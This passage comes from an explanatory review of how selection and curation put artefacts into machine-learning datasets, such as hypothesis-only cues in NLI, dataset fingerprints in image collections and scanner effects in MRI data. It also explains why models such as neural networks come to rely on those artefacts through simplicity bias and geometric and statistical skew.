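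Machine-learning researchers usually describe the safe kind of selection in terms of the whole input, x. If the chance of selection depends on x alone, then P(y | x, S=1) = P(y | x), where y is the label and S=1 means the example was selected. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) and many other works call this covariate shift. The subset may contain too many inputs of one kind, but the relation between each input and its label is unchanged. A model that had learned the right answer for every possible input would be unaffected.

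That protection is limited. A cow is visible in a photograph, so someone who selects photographs purely by how they look can still favour cows on grass. In the worked example, the selection would then depend only on the input, so P(y | x) would stay the same for every photograph, but P(y | a) would still rise from 0.5 to 0.64. This can mislead a model that relies on the grass, even though a model that uses the whole picture correctly is safe.

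### Biased writers and a test for artefacts

So far, S has described a choice from an existing pool. People who write examples to order have no such pool, but *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models them as if they were selecting from one. It starts from an ideal language task in which no single word gives any information about the label, so with two labels P(y | word) is 0.5 for every word. The paper calls this a competency problem because solving it requires understanding how words combine.

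Gardner and colleagues then imagine a person who draws examples from the ideal task. If an example contains a certain word and has a negative label, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. For the word "amazing" in film reviews, r would be high, because people seldom think of a negative review that contains it. The researchers claim only that the results resemble biases in real datasets, not that writers' minds work this way.

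In terms of S, positive examples with the word always get in, and negative examples with the word get in with probability 1 − r. The odds of a positive label given the word are therefore 1 to 1 − r, which makes the probability

P(y=1 | word, S=1) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 0.5 when r is 0, about 0.67 when r is 0.5, and about 0.91 when r is 0.9. Gardner and colleagues note that the ideal and biased data differ by covariate shift, so a kind of shift usually considered safe includes a process that fills a dataset with artefacts.

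The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so more examples from the same writers only bring the observed share closer to 1/(2 − r). Sampling noise can also create considerable correlations in a small subset, but these fade as more examples are collected. In a random subset of 100 examples with balanced labels, the best of 1,000 meaningless yes-or-no features would match the label in about 66 of them. Hiring more writers helps if their biases differ, because these tend to cancel out, but it doesn't reduce biases they share, such as those that come from the instructions they were all given.

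Gardner and colleagues also derive a statistical test. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences carry a certain label, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

measures how far p̂ lies from p₀, the share one would expect if the word carried no information. They applied this to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three labels, in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Here p₀ is 1/3. Because they were testing 28,000 words, they set the threshold very high, so that there was at most a 1% chance of flagging any word by accident. By that standard, a word that occurs 100 times must go with one label about 57% of the time, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%.

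A very large number of words passed, including "nobody", which earlier work on annotation artefacts had already found, and ordinary words such as "for", "to", "near" and "there". Earlier researchers had ranked words by how strongly they were associated with a label, which misses common words that are only weakly associated with one.

However, the test measures how certain one can be that a bias exists, and even a bias that clearly exists may be tiny. A word that goes with a label 36% of the time rather than 33% hardly helps to predict the label. When Gardner and colleagues ran the test on a random 24% of SNLI, far fewer words showed a significant bias, although the writers and their habits were the same. To see whether models pick up such biases, the team gave single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z scores with the 50 that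 had the lowest. On average, the model gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. For a model trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points. Models don't normally receive one-word inputs, as the team acknowledges, so the effect within full sentences could be different.

### Whether a correlated word has to be spurious

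Gardner and colleagues go further and call every correlation between a single word and a label spurious. This is hard to accept for "amazing", which predicts praise in real reviews and will probably continue to. They agree that relying on the word is useful for sorting film reviews accurately, and object only if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. The disagreement is therefore partly about the target task. For a program that sorts reviews, "amazing" is a core feature as long as it predicts praise equally well in the subset and in the reviews the program will sort.

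They also concede an exception. One of their datasets concerns whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun, as in "ate spaghetti with forks" (verb) and "ate spaghetti with meatballs" (noun). After "have", a phrase beginning with "of" almost always belongs to the noun, so this pair of words predicts the answer nearly perfectly. That correlation comes from English grammar rather than anyone's bias.

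Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, takes the objection further with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Suppose both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. A test based only on correlations would treat the two words alike, even though it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but not reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

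Eisenstein then asks what it would take for no word to carry any information about the label, using a toy language in which every review has a subject, a verb that may be negated and an adjective. Reviewers would have to praise pizza and sushi equally often, negation would have to be equally common in positive and negative reviews, and "wasn't delicious" would have to be as common among complaints as "was delicious" is among praise. People don't write this way, so nearly every real dataset will contain words that correlate with the label, even when no one has selected the data. Eisenstein concludes that a feature must correlate with the label to be spurious, but that correlation is not sufficient, and that identifying which correlated features are spurious takes knowledge of the subject.

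*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features by whether they are necessary or sufficient for a label. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced with something else that fits the context. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary, because removing it can turn a contradiction into something else, but it is rarely sufficient. A model has to use it together with the rest of the sentence, and goes wrong only when it treats the word as sufficient by itself.

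A feature can be a real clue to the label and still have its correlation exaggerated by selection. Joshi and colleagues point out that crowd workers who had to write a contradiction tended to negate the sentence they were given. The link between "not" and contradiction in such data therefore comes partly from the word's meaning and partly from the workers' habit. In the selection formula, P(y | a) is the real link and the ratio of selection rates is what the habit added, but the dataset contains only their product. A test that compares a label's frequency in the subset with 50%, or with a third, cannot show how much of a correlation is an artefact, because that requires an estimate of P(y | a) from the target task.

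### Making a correlation by choosing patients

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) deliberately created correlations by choosing which patients supplied which images. They used breast MRI scans from more than 900 patients at one university hospital, all with confirmed invasive cancer. Each scan has about 250 slices, and the task was to tell slices with a tumour from those without. They left out the slices at the edges of tumours.

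Every patient had cancer, so each scan could supply both tumour slices and tumour-free slices. The team set aside 150 random patients as a test set, with both kinds of slice from each. From the remaining patients, they took tumour slices only from those with one property and tumour-free slices only from those with another. In one subset, for example, every tumour slice came from a scanner with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and every tumour-free slice from a 3-tesla scanner. The images and labels were real, but the selection rate in the formula was zero for tumour slices from 3-tesla scanners and for tumour-free slices from 1.5-tesla scanners.

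The team chose the best version of each model using validation images that came from different patients but followed the same rule. The table gives accuracy for two standard image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B, both pretrained on ImageNet.

| Property tied to the label | ResNet-50, validation | ResNet-50, test | ViT-B, validation | ViT-B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (400 random patients) | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
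| Magnetic field strength | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Menopause | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

When field strength was tied to the label, both networks were almost perfect on validation images but close to guessing on the test set. Won and colleagues report that the networks had learned to classify 1.5-tesla images as positive and 3-tesla images as negative. Ten repetitions with different random patients gave the same pattern. The smaller number of images can't explain the drop, because networks trained on even fewer images, from 150 random patients, scored 0.77 and 0.79 on the test set. Looking at the images would not have exposed the problem, since the team could not tell the two kinds of scan apart by eye.

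Both networks generalised just as badly after training on another subset, scoring 1.00 on validation and 0.52 on the test set. But the team had turned images in that subset upside down according to their label, so the result shows what careless image processing can do, not the effect of choosing patients.

The selection by field strength left no counterexamples, which ordinary curation seldom does. The team also looked at more than 100 properties and reported only a handful, and many of the others had too few patients or too many missing records to use. The experiment therefore shows that choosing patients can alone create a damaging correlation, but not how often this happens by accident.

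The ethnicity subset was just as one-sided, with every tumour slice from a white patient and every tumour-free slice from an Asian one, yet accuracy on the test set fell only to about 0.7. A network that could detect ethnicity from a slice would have been nearly perfect on the validation images, but neither network came close. The networks showed no sign of using the correlation with surgery type.

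## Evidence that curated datasets carry recognisable marks

Won and colleagues added their correlations deliberately. Researchers mostly use two tests to find out whether ordinary datasets contain similar patterns. In one, they train a classifier to tell which dataset an example came from. In the other, they hide part of each input, such as the picture that a question is about, and see whether a model can still predict the label. A good score on either test shows that the data contains a pattern, whether or not other models use it.

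### Name That Dataset

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve object recognition datasets, including ImageNet. The classifier's task, which they called "Name That Dataset", was to identify which dataset a new image came from. Its best accuracy was 39%, compared with 8% for guessing, and accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

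Much of this reflected the different aims of the collections, which varied in whether they held whole scenes or single objects, and professional photographs or snapshots. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cars alone, cropped from images in five of the datasets. The classifier identified the correct dataset for 61% of the cars, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, PASCAL VOC showed cars from unusual angles, and small objects often hid part of the car in LabelMe.

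The pair also measured how much the differences matter for an ordinary task. For each of six datasets, they trained a classifier to find pictures with a car in them, using 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without, and tested it on all six. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which rates from 0 to 100 how well a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them. The classifiers averaged 53.4 on their own datasets and 27.5 on the others. Training set size and test set difficulty can't explain the gap, because the training sets were equal in size and every test set counts equally in both averages. Comparisons based on a single classifier are less reliable. One trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on the other datasets, mainly because two of them were very easy.

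Torralba and Efros suggested several causes. Collectors prefer certain kinds of picture, and photographers frame objects in similar ways (in an image search for "mug", nearly all the handles pointed right). Labellers use different names for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn". Finally, a dataset defines a car partly by its pictures of things that are not cars, and those may be a poor sample of everything else. To test this last idea, they ran car detectors trained on one dataset against car-free examples pooled from all six. Scores fell by 16% to 20% for three of the datasets but not for ImageNet, whose car-free pictures were more varied.

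### The same game with web-scale collections

The datasets of 2011 were small, and some were narrow by design. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with huge collections built to be general: YFCC (100 million images from Flickr), CC (12 million web images with text) and DataComp (a billion images with text from Common Crawl, an organisation that collects web pages). A network trained on a million images from each correctly classified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, although they could browse the training images without a time limit.

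As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC and treated them as separate datasets. With few enough training images, the network could memorise which sample each one came from, but it did no better than guessing on new images. The real datasets must therefore differ in ways that carry over to new images.

The pair tried all twenty combinations of three datasets from a list of six. Accuracy was above 80% in sixteen of them. The other four, which ranged from 63% to 72%, were the only ones that included both DataComp and LAION, which both come from Common Crawl. A network that always recognised the third dataset and guessed between these two would score 67%. This suggests that much of what the network recognises comes from where people gathered the images.

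Researchers disagree about what the network is recognising. Liu and He tested whether it was picking up technical traces, such as how each collection's files were compressed. When they added noise, blurred the images or changed the colours in both training and testing, accuracy stayed above 75%. When they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, it was still 68.4%. They concluded that such traces were not the main explanation.

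Saleknia and Sabokrou argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) that these checks missed the most important trace, which comes from resizing. The datasets' images have different original sizes, and developers resize them all to the same dimensions before training. Shrinking a large photograph leaves different patterns in the pixels from shrinking a small one, and blurring or recolouring does not reliably remove them. In their experiments, networks could tell the datasets apart well even when the images were computer-generated patterns with no real content. They also point out that a network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers scored 72.4% in Liu and He's tests, far above the human experts, which would be odd if the game required understanding what the pictures show.

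Saleknia and Sabokrou measured content alone using DINOv2, a network trained to give the same description to differently cropped and resized versions of an image. They grouped the images by these descriptions, without using information about which dataset each came from, and the groups matched the datasets at a rate close to chance.

However, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, had already found differences in content using a different method. They replaced every image from YFCC, CC and DataComp with a version that keeps only part of its information, and trained a new classifier for each type of replacement. Their classifier scored 82.0% with the original images.

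| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map of what each pixel shows (wall, sky and so on) | 69.8% |
| A paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| One sentence describing the image | 63.8% |
| The image's average colour | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Written descriptions contain no pixels, so resizing can hardly explain the 63.8% score obtained from them. According to Zeng and colleagues, YFCC has more outdoor scenes and people, while DataComp has many digital graphics. The grouping test could easily miss such differences, because an algorithm that sorts images without knowing their source will divide them by whatever varies most, which may not be what separates the datasets. On balance, the datasets differ in both content and technical traces. It is unclear how much each contributes to the 84.7%, so that figure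 does not measure how much the images differ in content.

Technical traces still count as marks, like those that the different scanners left at Mount Sinai.

### Choosing by the picture or by the caption

Name That Dataset shows that collections differ, but it doesn't show which step in making them caused the difference. ImageNet's workers saw each picture before they voted on it. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) tested the effect of this step by rebuilding the dataset with pictures chosen only by their captions.

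LAIONet is a dataset of 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, taken from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images with text. An image was included only if its caption contained one of the names of an ImageNet category and was close in meaning to the category's name and definition, as measured by CLIP. The second condition was necessary because some names have other meanings, such as "puma", which is another name for the cougar but on the web usually means the brand.

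Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet. LAIONet's pictures did not seem to be harder, since CLIP's accuracy differed by only two points between the datasets. However, CLIP was used to help select those pictures, which may have given it an advantage. The datasets differed more clearly in variety, as Shirali and Hardt found that pictures within a category were significantly less alike in LAIONet than in ImageNet for almost two-thirds of the categories. The models also did worst on LAIONet in the categories where it was more varied than ImageNet.

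Their explanation can be put in terms of the selection variable S. Let X be the picture and T its caption. If selection depends only on the caption, then among pictures with the same caption, the selected ones are no different from the rest:

P(X | T, S=1) = P(X | T)

A short caption doesn't specify most of what a picture shows. "Our dog at the beach" could describe a close-up or a distant speck by the water. Someone choosing by caption would accept both, but someone who sees the pictures may well reject the speck. In that case, selection depends directly on X, and typical pictures are the most likely to be included.

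In the first of three tests of this explanation, Shirali and Hardt used ImageNetV2, a group of test sets that other researchers had built with different levels of agreement among the workers. In the version where an average of 73% of workers had accepted each picture, the pictures were about as varied as LAIONet's. In the version where 93% had, the pictures were more alike, as in ImageNet.

The pair also looked at the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for about a third of ImageNet's pictures. Most of these texts matched the picture's category well, but a sizeable minority did not. The poorly matched texts were on average closer to 200 or more other categories than to the picture's own, so the text alone is unlikely to explain why those pictures were included. They then searched LAION for the captions most similar to the Flickr texts. The pictures they found were significantly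 more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of categories.

The ImageNetV2 comparison is the most direct evidence, because the datasets differed in how strictly people judged the pictures. The other two pieces of evidence depend on how complete the recovered texts are, and many of those texts had no close match in LAION. Shirali and Hardt also can't rule out that the search engines themselves used visual features to choose the candidates. LAION was also partly selected by picture, since its makers used CLIP to discard images that did not fit their text. That probably made LAIONet less varied, in which case the comparison understates the effect.

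Low variety makes artefacts more likely, though it is not itself an artefact. When the pictures in a category resemble one another, shared features such as a typical background or angle predict the category better than they would if the pictures were more varied.

### Sentences that give away their label

In text datasets, researchers can look for marks tied directly to the label. The best-studied case is natural language inference (NLI), the task behind SNLI, a dataset that Gardner and colleagues later tested word by word. Each example is a premise sentence followed by a hypothesis sentence, labelled "entailment" (the hypothesis follows from the premise), "contradiction" or "neutral" (neither).

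The crowd workers who built SNLI received a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on a loading dock. The neutral one is that the woman is selling the sticks to support her family, and the contradictory one is that she is not taking money for them.

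The label describes a relation between two sentences, so it should be hard to predict from only one of them. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. This is a partial-input baseline, a model given only part of the input, which should not be enough for the task. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI's test examples, while always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from more varied sources, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

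The hypotheses contained plenty of clues:

- Entailed hypotheses often used general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", because workers replaced a dog with an animal or a beach with the outdoors.
- Neutral hypotheses often added a detail ("tall", "sad", "favorite") or a reason, so "because" was a clue.
- Contradictions often contained "nobody", "no" or "sleeping", since someone who is asleep is not doing whatever the caption describes. "Cat" was another clue, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs.

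Length was also informative. The median neutral hypothesis had nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers copied some of these habits from the example in their instructions. Its premise was two dogs running through a field. The entailed hypothesis mentioned animals outdoors, the neutral one had puppies running to catch a stick, and the contradiction had the pets sitting on a couch. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) suggests selection bias as a possible cause of these habits, and Gardner and colleagues later modelled them that way.

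Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a similar test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). For two of the datasets, people had been asked to write the hypotheses. For five, people had only labelled pairs of sentences that came from elsewhere. Researchers had produced the other three automatically from datasets made for different tasks.

| Dataset | How it was made | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
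|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written to order | 69% | 34% |
| MultiNLI | Written to order | 56% | 35% |
| SciTail | Labelled pairs | 67% | 60% |
| JOCI | Labelled pairs | 63% | 57% |
| Add-one | Labelled pairs | 85% | 85% |
| SICK | Labelled pairs | 57% | 57% |
| MPE | Labelled pairs | 42% | 42% |
| SPR | Converted | 87% | 65% |
| FN+ | Converted | 61% | 57% |
| DPR | Converted | 50% | 50% |

Poliak and colleagues tested a baseline that sees only the hypothesis, not the premise, on ten natural language inference datasets. It was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of them, by the widest margin on SNLI. In their counts for SNLI, "nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions.

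MPE's premises are photo captions, like SNLI's, but its hypotheses came from other captions rather than from workers trying to produce a particular label. Its words were much less tied to labels. "Sitting", for instance, appeared with contradiction 51% of the time. MPE is far smaller than SNLI and uses four captions as the premise, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the writing task, rather than the subject matter, produced the words that give away the label.

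Automatic methods leave marks too. A program created FN+ by replacing words with possible paraphrases, and a bad replacement often made the sentence ungrammatical as well as false. Poliak and colleagues read 100 hypotheses that their model had classified correctly, 50 as entailed and 50 as not entailed. They found that 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the others, so the model may have learned to spot bad grammar.

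### Stories without the story and questions without the picture

The Story Cloze task, in which a system reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings, has a similar problem. Poliak and colleagues describe an earlier team's classifier that used only the style of the endings and still matched or beat every other system of its time. The people who wrote the wrong endings had evidently written them in a different style from the right ones.

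In visual question answering (VQA), a system answers a question about a photograph. A question-only baseline answers without seeing the photograph, and would do well if, say, most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer yes. Gururangan and colleagues cite three studies, from 2016 and 2017, in which leading VQA systems exploited biases in the dataset. They also cite a study of a task in which models have to find the object in a picture that a phrase refers to. Complex models did well even without the phrase.

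### Recognising the writer

Many workers share the habit of using give-away words such as "nobody". Individual workers also have their own habits, and often a few of them write most of a dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied this in three datasets for which they knew who had written each example. MultiNLI had about 400,000 examples by 380 people. OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, had 5,457 examples by 84 people, and one person wrote 24% of the data they examined. CommonsenseQA had 11,096 examples by 132 people.

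Telling a language model who had written each example raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. Accuracy also rose on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, but that gain could have been due to chance.

The model could also often identify an example's writer from its text. Geva and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a writer's examples the model identified with how often its attributions to that writer were correct. Scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 for the five most productive writers of MultiNLI.

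The team then tested models on examples by writers whose work was not in the training data, using five small groups of writers per dataset. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for each of the five groups was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random test set of the same size. On the other two datasets, it fell for only about half of the groups.

Accuracy could drop on a new writer's questions because that writer's questions are harder. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved between 10% and 30% of one productive writer's examples into the training set, keeping its size the same, and tested the model on the rest. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had done worse because it hadn't seen how that person writes, not because the questions were harder. The same change made little difference on MultiNLI.

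MultiNLI therefore has obvious give-away words, but its individual writers are hard to recognise. Its marks seem to come mostly from habits its writers shared.

### When a mark is an artefact

Knowing where an example came from helps a model only if the source also predicts the label, as the hospital did in the pneumonia data, so a recognisable dataset isn't necessarily harmful. Suppose someone pools YFCC and DataComp to train a cat detector. A network gains nothing from telling the two apart if 2% of the pictures in each show a cat. But if nearly all the cats come from YFCC, whose pictures are darker on average, the network can use darkness to predict whether a picture shows a cat.

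Being recognisable shows only that a dataset differs from the others. A model trained on it may be less accurate on other datasets even if it has learned no false clues. The "Name That Dataset" game also does not show which dataset is unrepresentative. Torralba and Efros point out that comparing a dataset with the real visual world would require another dataset, which could also be biased.

A partial-input baseline comes closer to showing an artefact, since it finds features that predict the label, but some of those features are legitimate. Many hypotheses in SPR state whether something in the premise was conscious, and the baseline could label them without the premise because experts are conscious and a campaign is not, which is also true outside the dataset. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias from bad grammar in FN+, though they add that such examples don't test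 whether a model can reason from the premise. The fair comparison for a baseline is therefore what a well-informed person could guess from the same partial input, which may be well above chance.

A low partial-input score does not show that a dataset is clean, either. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. This overlap is a strong clue to the label, but a model that never sees the premise can't detect it. (HANS, a later test set, targets clues of this kind.) A partial-input score also means little without the full-input score for comparison. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes this problem in a dataset of examples that people wrote, over three rounds, to fool existing models. In the second and third rounds, a model that saw only the hypothesis scored 42.6% and 41.5%, much lower than such models score on SNLI, but a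 model trained on the same data that saw both sentences scored only 43.3% and 43.0%.

Two further pieces of evidence are needed. The first is an estimate of how the feature relates to the label in the target task. The selection formula requires this estimate, and it has to come from examples gathered in a different way. The second is evidence that a trained model uses the feature. In MultiNLI, the odds of a contradiction are nearly three times as high when "never" appears as when it does not, but Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that this alone does not show whether a model relies on the word.

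Their method looks for such features and then tests whether a classifier relies on them. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that detects it. The researchers keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites examples to remove each pattern while keeping the relation between the two sentences, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's prediction changes. The search also found suspicious patterns in RewardBench2, a 2025 set of preferred and rejected answers, so the problem is not confined to older datasets.

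Ravuru and Srivastava applied the full procedure to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models fine-tuned on MultiNLI. Of ten patterns that predicted a label in the data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. For sentiment classifiers, they found patterns in the data but no evidence that the models relied on any of them.

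## Why models rely on the marks

BERT and RoBERTa used some of the patterns in MultiNLI but not others. Sometimes an artefact carries information about the label that the core features lack, and any learner trained for accuracy will use it. But models also use artefacts when a core feature alone would be enough to predict the label.

### When the artefact adds information

Suppose a subset has two equally common labels. A core feature matches the label in 85% of examples and an artefact matches it in 95%, and for any given label the two make their mistakes independently. By Bayes' rule, the best way to combine them is to give each feature a weight equal to the log-odds of its being right:

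core feature: ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73

artefact: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

The most accurate rule adds the weights of the features that point to a positive label, subtracts the weights of those that point to a negative one, and predicts the label from the sign of the total. The artefact has a weight of 2.94 and the core feature has a weight of 1.73, so the rule follows the artefact whenever the two disagree. The core feature affects only the rule's confidence, which is 99% when the two agree and 77% when they don't.

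| Rule | Accuracy in the subset | Accuracy where the artefact is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for the subset | 95% | 50% |
| Core feature alone | 85% | 85% |

More data from the same source would not help, because the artefact really matches the label 95% of the time there. A better learning algorithm would not help either, because the rule that follows the artefact is already the most accurate one for the subset.

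Better core features help. With a second, independent core feature that is also right 85% of the time, the two have a combined weight of 3.47 and outweigh the artefact whenever they agree. The best rule then scores 96.5% in the subset and 85% where the artefact is uninformative, and 85% is the most the two core features could achieve alone.

The pneumonia network was probably like the first example, because the hospital an image came from predicted the label better than anything the network found in images from a single hospital. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this a structural failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), and cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. A doctor may know things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate predictor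 for those photographs has to use the ink.

### Simplicity bias

A cow's shape distinguishes it from a camel almost perfectly, so a model could ignore the grass and the sand without losing accuracy. One explanation for why models don't ignore them is that backgrounds are easier to learn than shapes.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the network's numbers in many small steps, each chosen to reduce the error on the training examples. This procedure tends to find simple rules, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. They had mostly treated it as a benefit, because it helps to explain why large networks don't simply overfit. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examined its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In their example, colour separates white swans from most bears but fails on polar bears. Shape would separate nearly all of them,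 but it takes a more complicated rule.

Researchers built artificial datasets in which each example is a list of numbers and each number is a feature. For the simple feature, positive examples lie above zero and negative ones below, so one threshold separates them. For the complex features, positive and negative examples alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. Both kinds of feature predict the label perfectly.

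To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but did not change when they shuffled all the complex ones, even when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. When the team removed the simple feature from the data, the networks learned the complex features with 100% accuracy.

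The team also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. After training, the weight on the simple feature is roughly √d times the weight on a complex one, where d is the number of features. The complex feature's weight hardly moves from its random starting value.

In a version with images, each picture had a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph, with a 0 over every car and a 1 over every truck. Four standard image networks classified the pictures by the digit and ignored the photograph. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the digit did add some information, which weakens this evidence.

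In the most telling experiment, a simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while complex features were each right every time. The networks relied only on the simple feature, which an ideal learner would have ignored, and scored about 95% on held-out examples. They fitted at least 98% of their training examples, so they had probably memorised many of those where the simple feature was wrong. An extensive search over training settings did not fix the problem.

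Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial datasets. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that, because there is no general definition of a feature, researchers have used datasets in which features are easy to define. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it is a hypothesis that artefacts in real datasets tend to be the simple features. This is plausible for the colour of a background or the word "nobody", but less so for the look of a particular hospital's films.

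Simplicity bias can also do harm where there is no artefact. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, a 2022 paper, argues that this bias can disadvantage one group of examples, even in balanced data without obvious shortcuts, if that group is more complex for the model than the others.

### Skewed groups

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why models use artefacts even when neither explanation applies. In the tasks they studied, the core feature predicts the label perfectly, a model can use it with a single straight boundary, and the artefact sometimes predicts the wrong label. They found two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

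Geometric skew affects the max-margin classifier, which is the straight boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. This classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The team observed that fitting more examples takes larger weights, and they suspect this is because a bigger sample contains more unusual cases.

Suppose a subset has 950 cows and camels on their usual backgrounds and 50 on the opposite ones. A classifier that ignores the background needs core weights large enough for all 1,000 animals. If it puts some weight on the background, that weight supplies much of the margin for the 950, and the core weights only need to be large enough for the other 50. This takes smaller weights overall, so the max-margin classifier uses the background.

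Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the 50 exceptions divided by the size needed for all 1,000. If the background is coded as +1 or −1, its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When r is 0.04, for example, w is at least 0.6. An animal that just reaches a score of 1 on its usual background then loses at least 1.2 when the background changes, so the classifier gets it wrong. As the number of exceptions approaches the number of other examples, r rises towards 1 and the upper limit on w falls towards 0.

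Statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. If all cows look the same and all camels look the same apart from the background, the max-margin classifier ignores the background, and gradient descent would eventually ignore it too. But at the start of training, every example has about the same error and so affects the weights about equally. If the background matches the label 95% of the time, its weight initially grows about 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 times as fast as the core feature's weight.

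Later steps undo this, but they get smaller as the errors do. The background's contribution relative to the core feature's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, what remains after 1,000 steps would not halve until about the millionth step. The upper bound on what remains also grows with ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the background matches the label. This is the same log-odds that gave the artefact its weight of 2.94.

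To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with an artefact that matched the label and one with an artefact that contradicted it. They then repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Repetition leaves the geometry of the data unchanged, but networks trained on the repeated data were more easily misled when the artefact changed, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs. Duplicates in a dataset can therefore strengthen a shortcut even though they add no information.

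The team also proved that a linear classifier on these easy tasks does not rely on the artefact when neither skew is present. Real tasks are harder, and a classifier may rely on an artefact there for other reasons.

### Features that are easy to pick up

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label (predictivity) from how easily a model can extract it from the input (availability). They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a second feature that was right at most 90% of the time. They made the second feature more available by multiplying its values, so that it took up more of the input. Some reliance on a correlated feature is correct, so they compared each model with the statistically best classifier for the same data.

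Neural networks relied too heavily on the other feature when it was 64 times larger and right 85% of the time, and the bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed relatively little of it. Hermann and colleagues explained this difference mathematically, using approximations that suit very wide networks. In their analysis, availability does not affect linear networks, but networks of ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive, always favour the more available of two equally predictive features.

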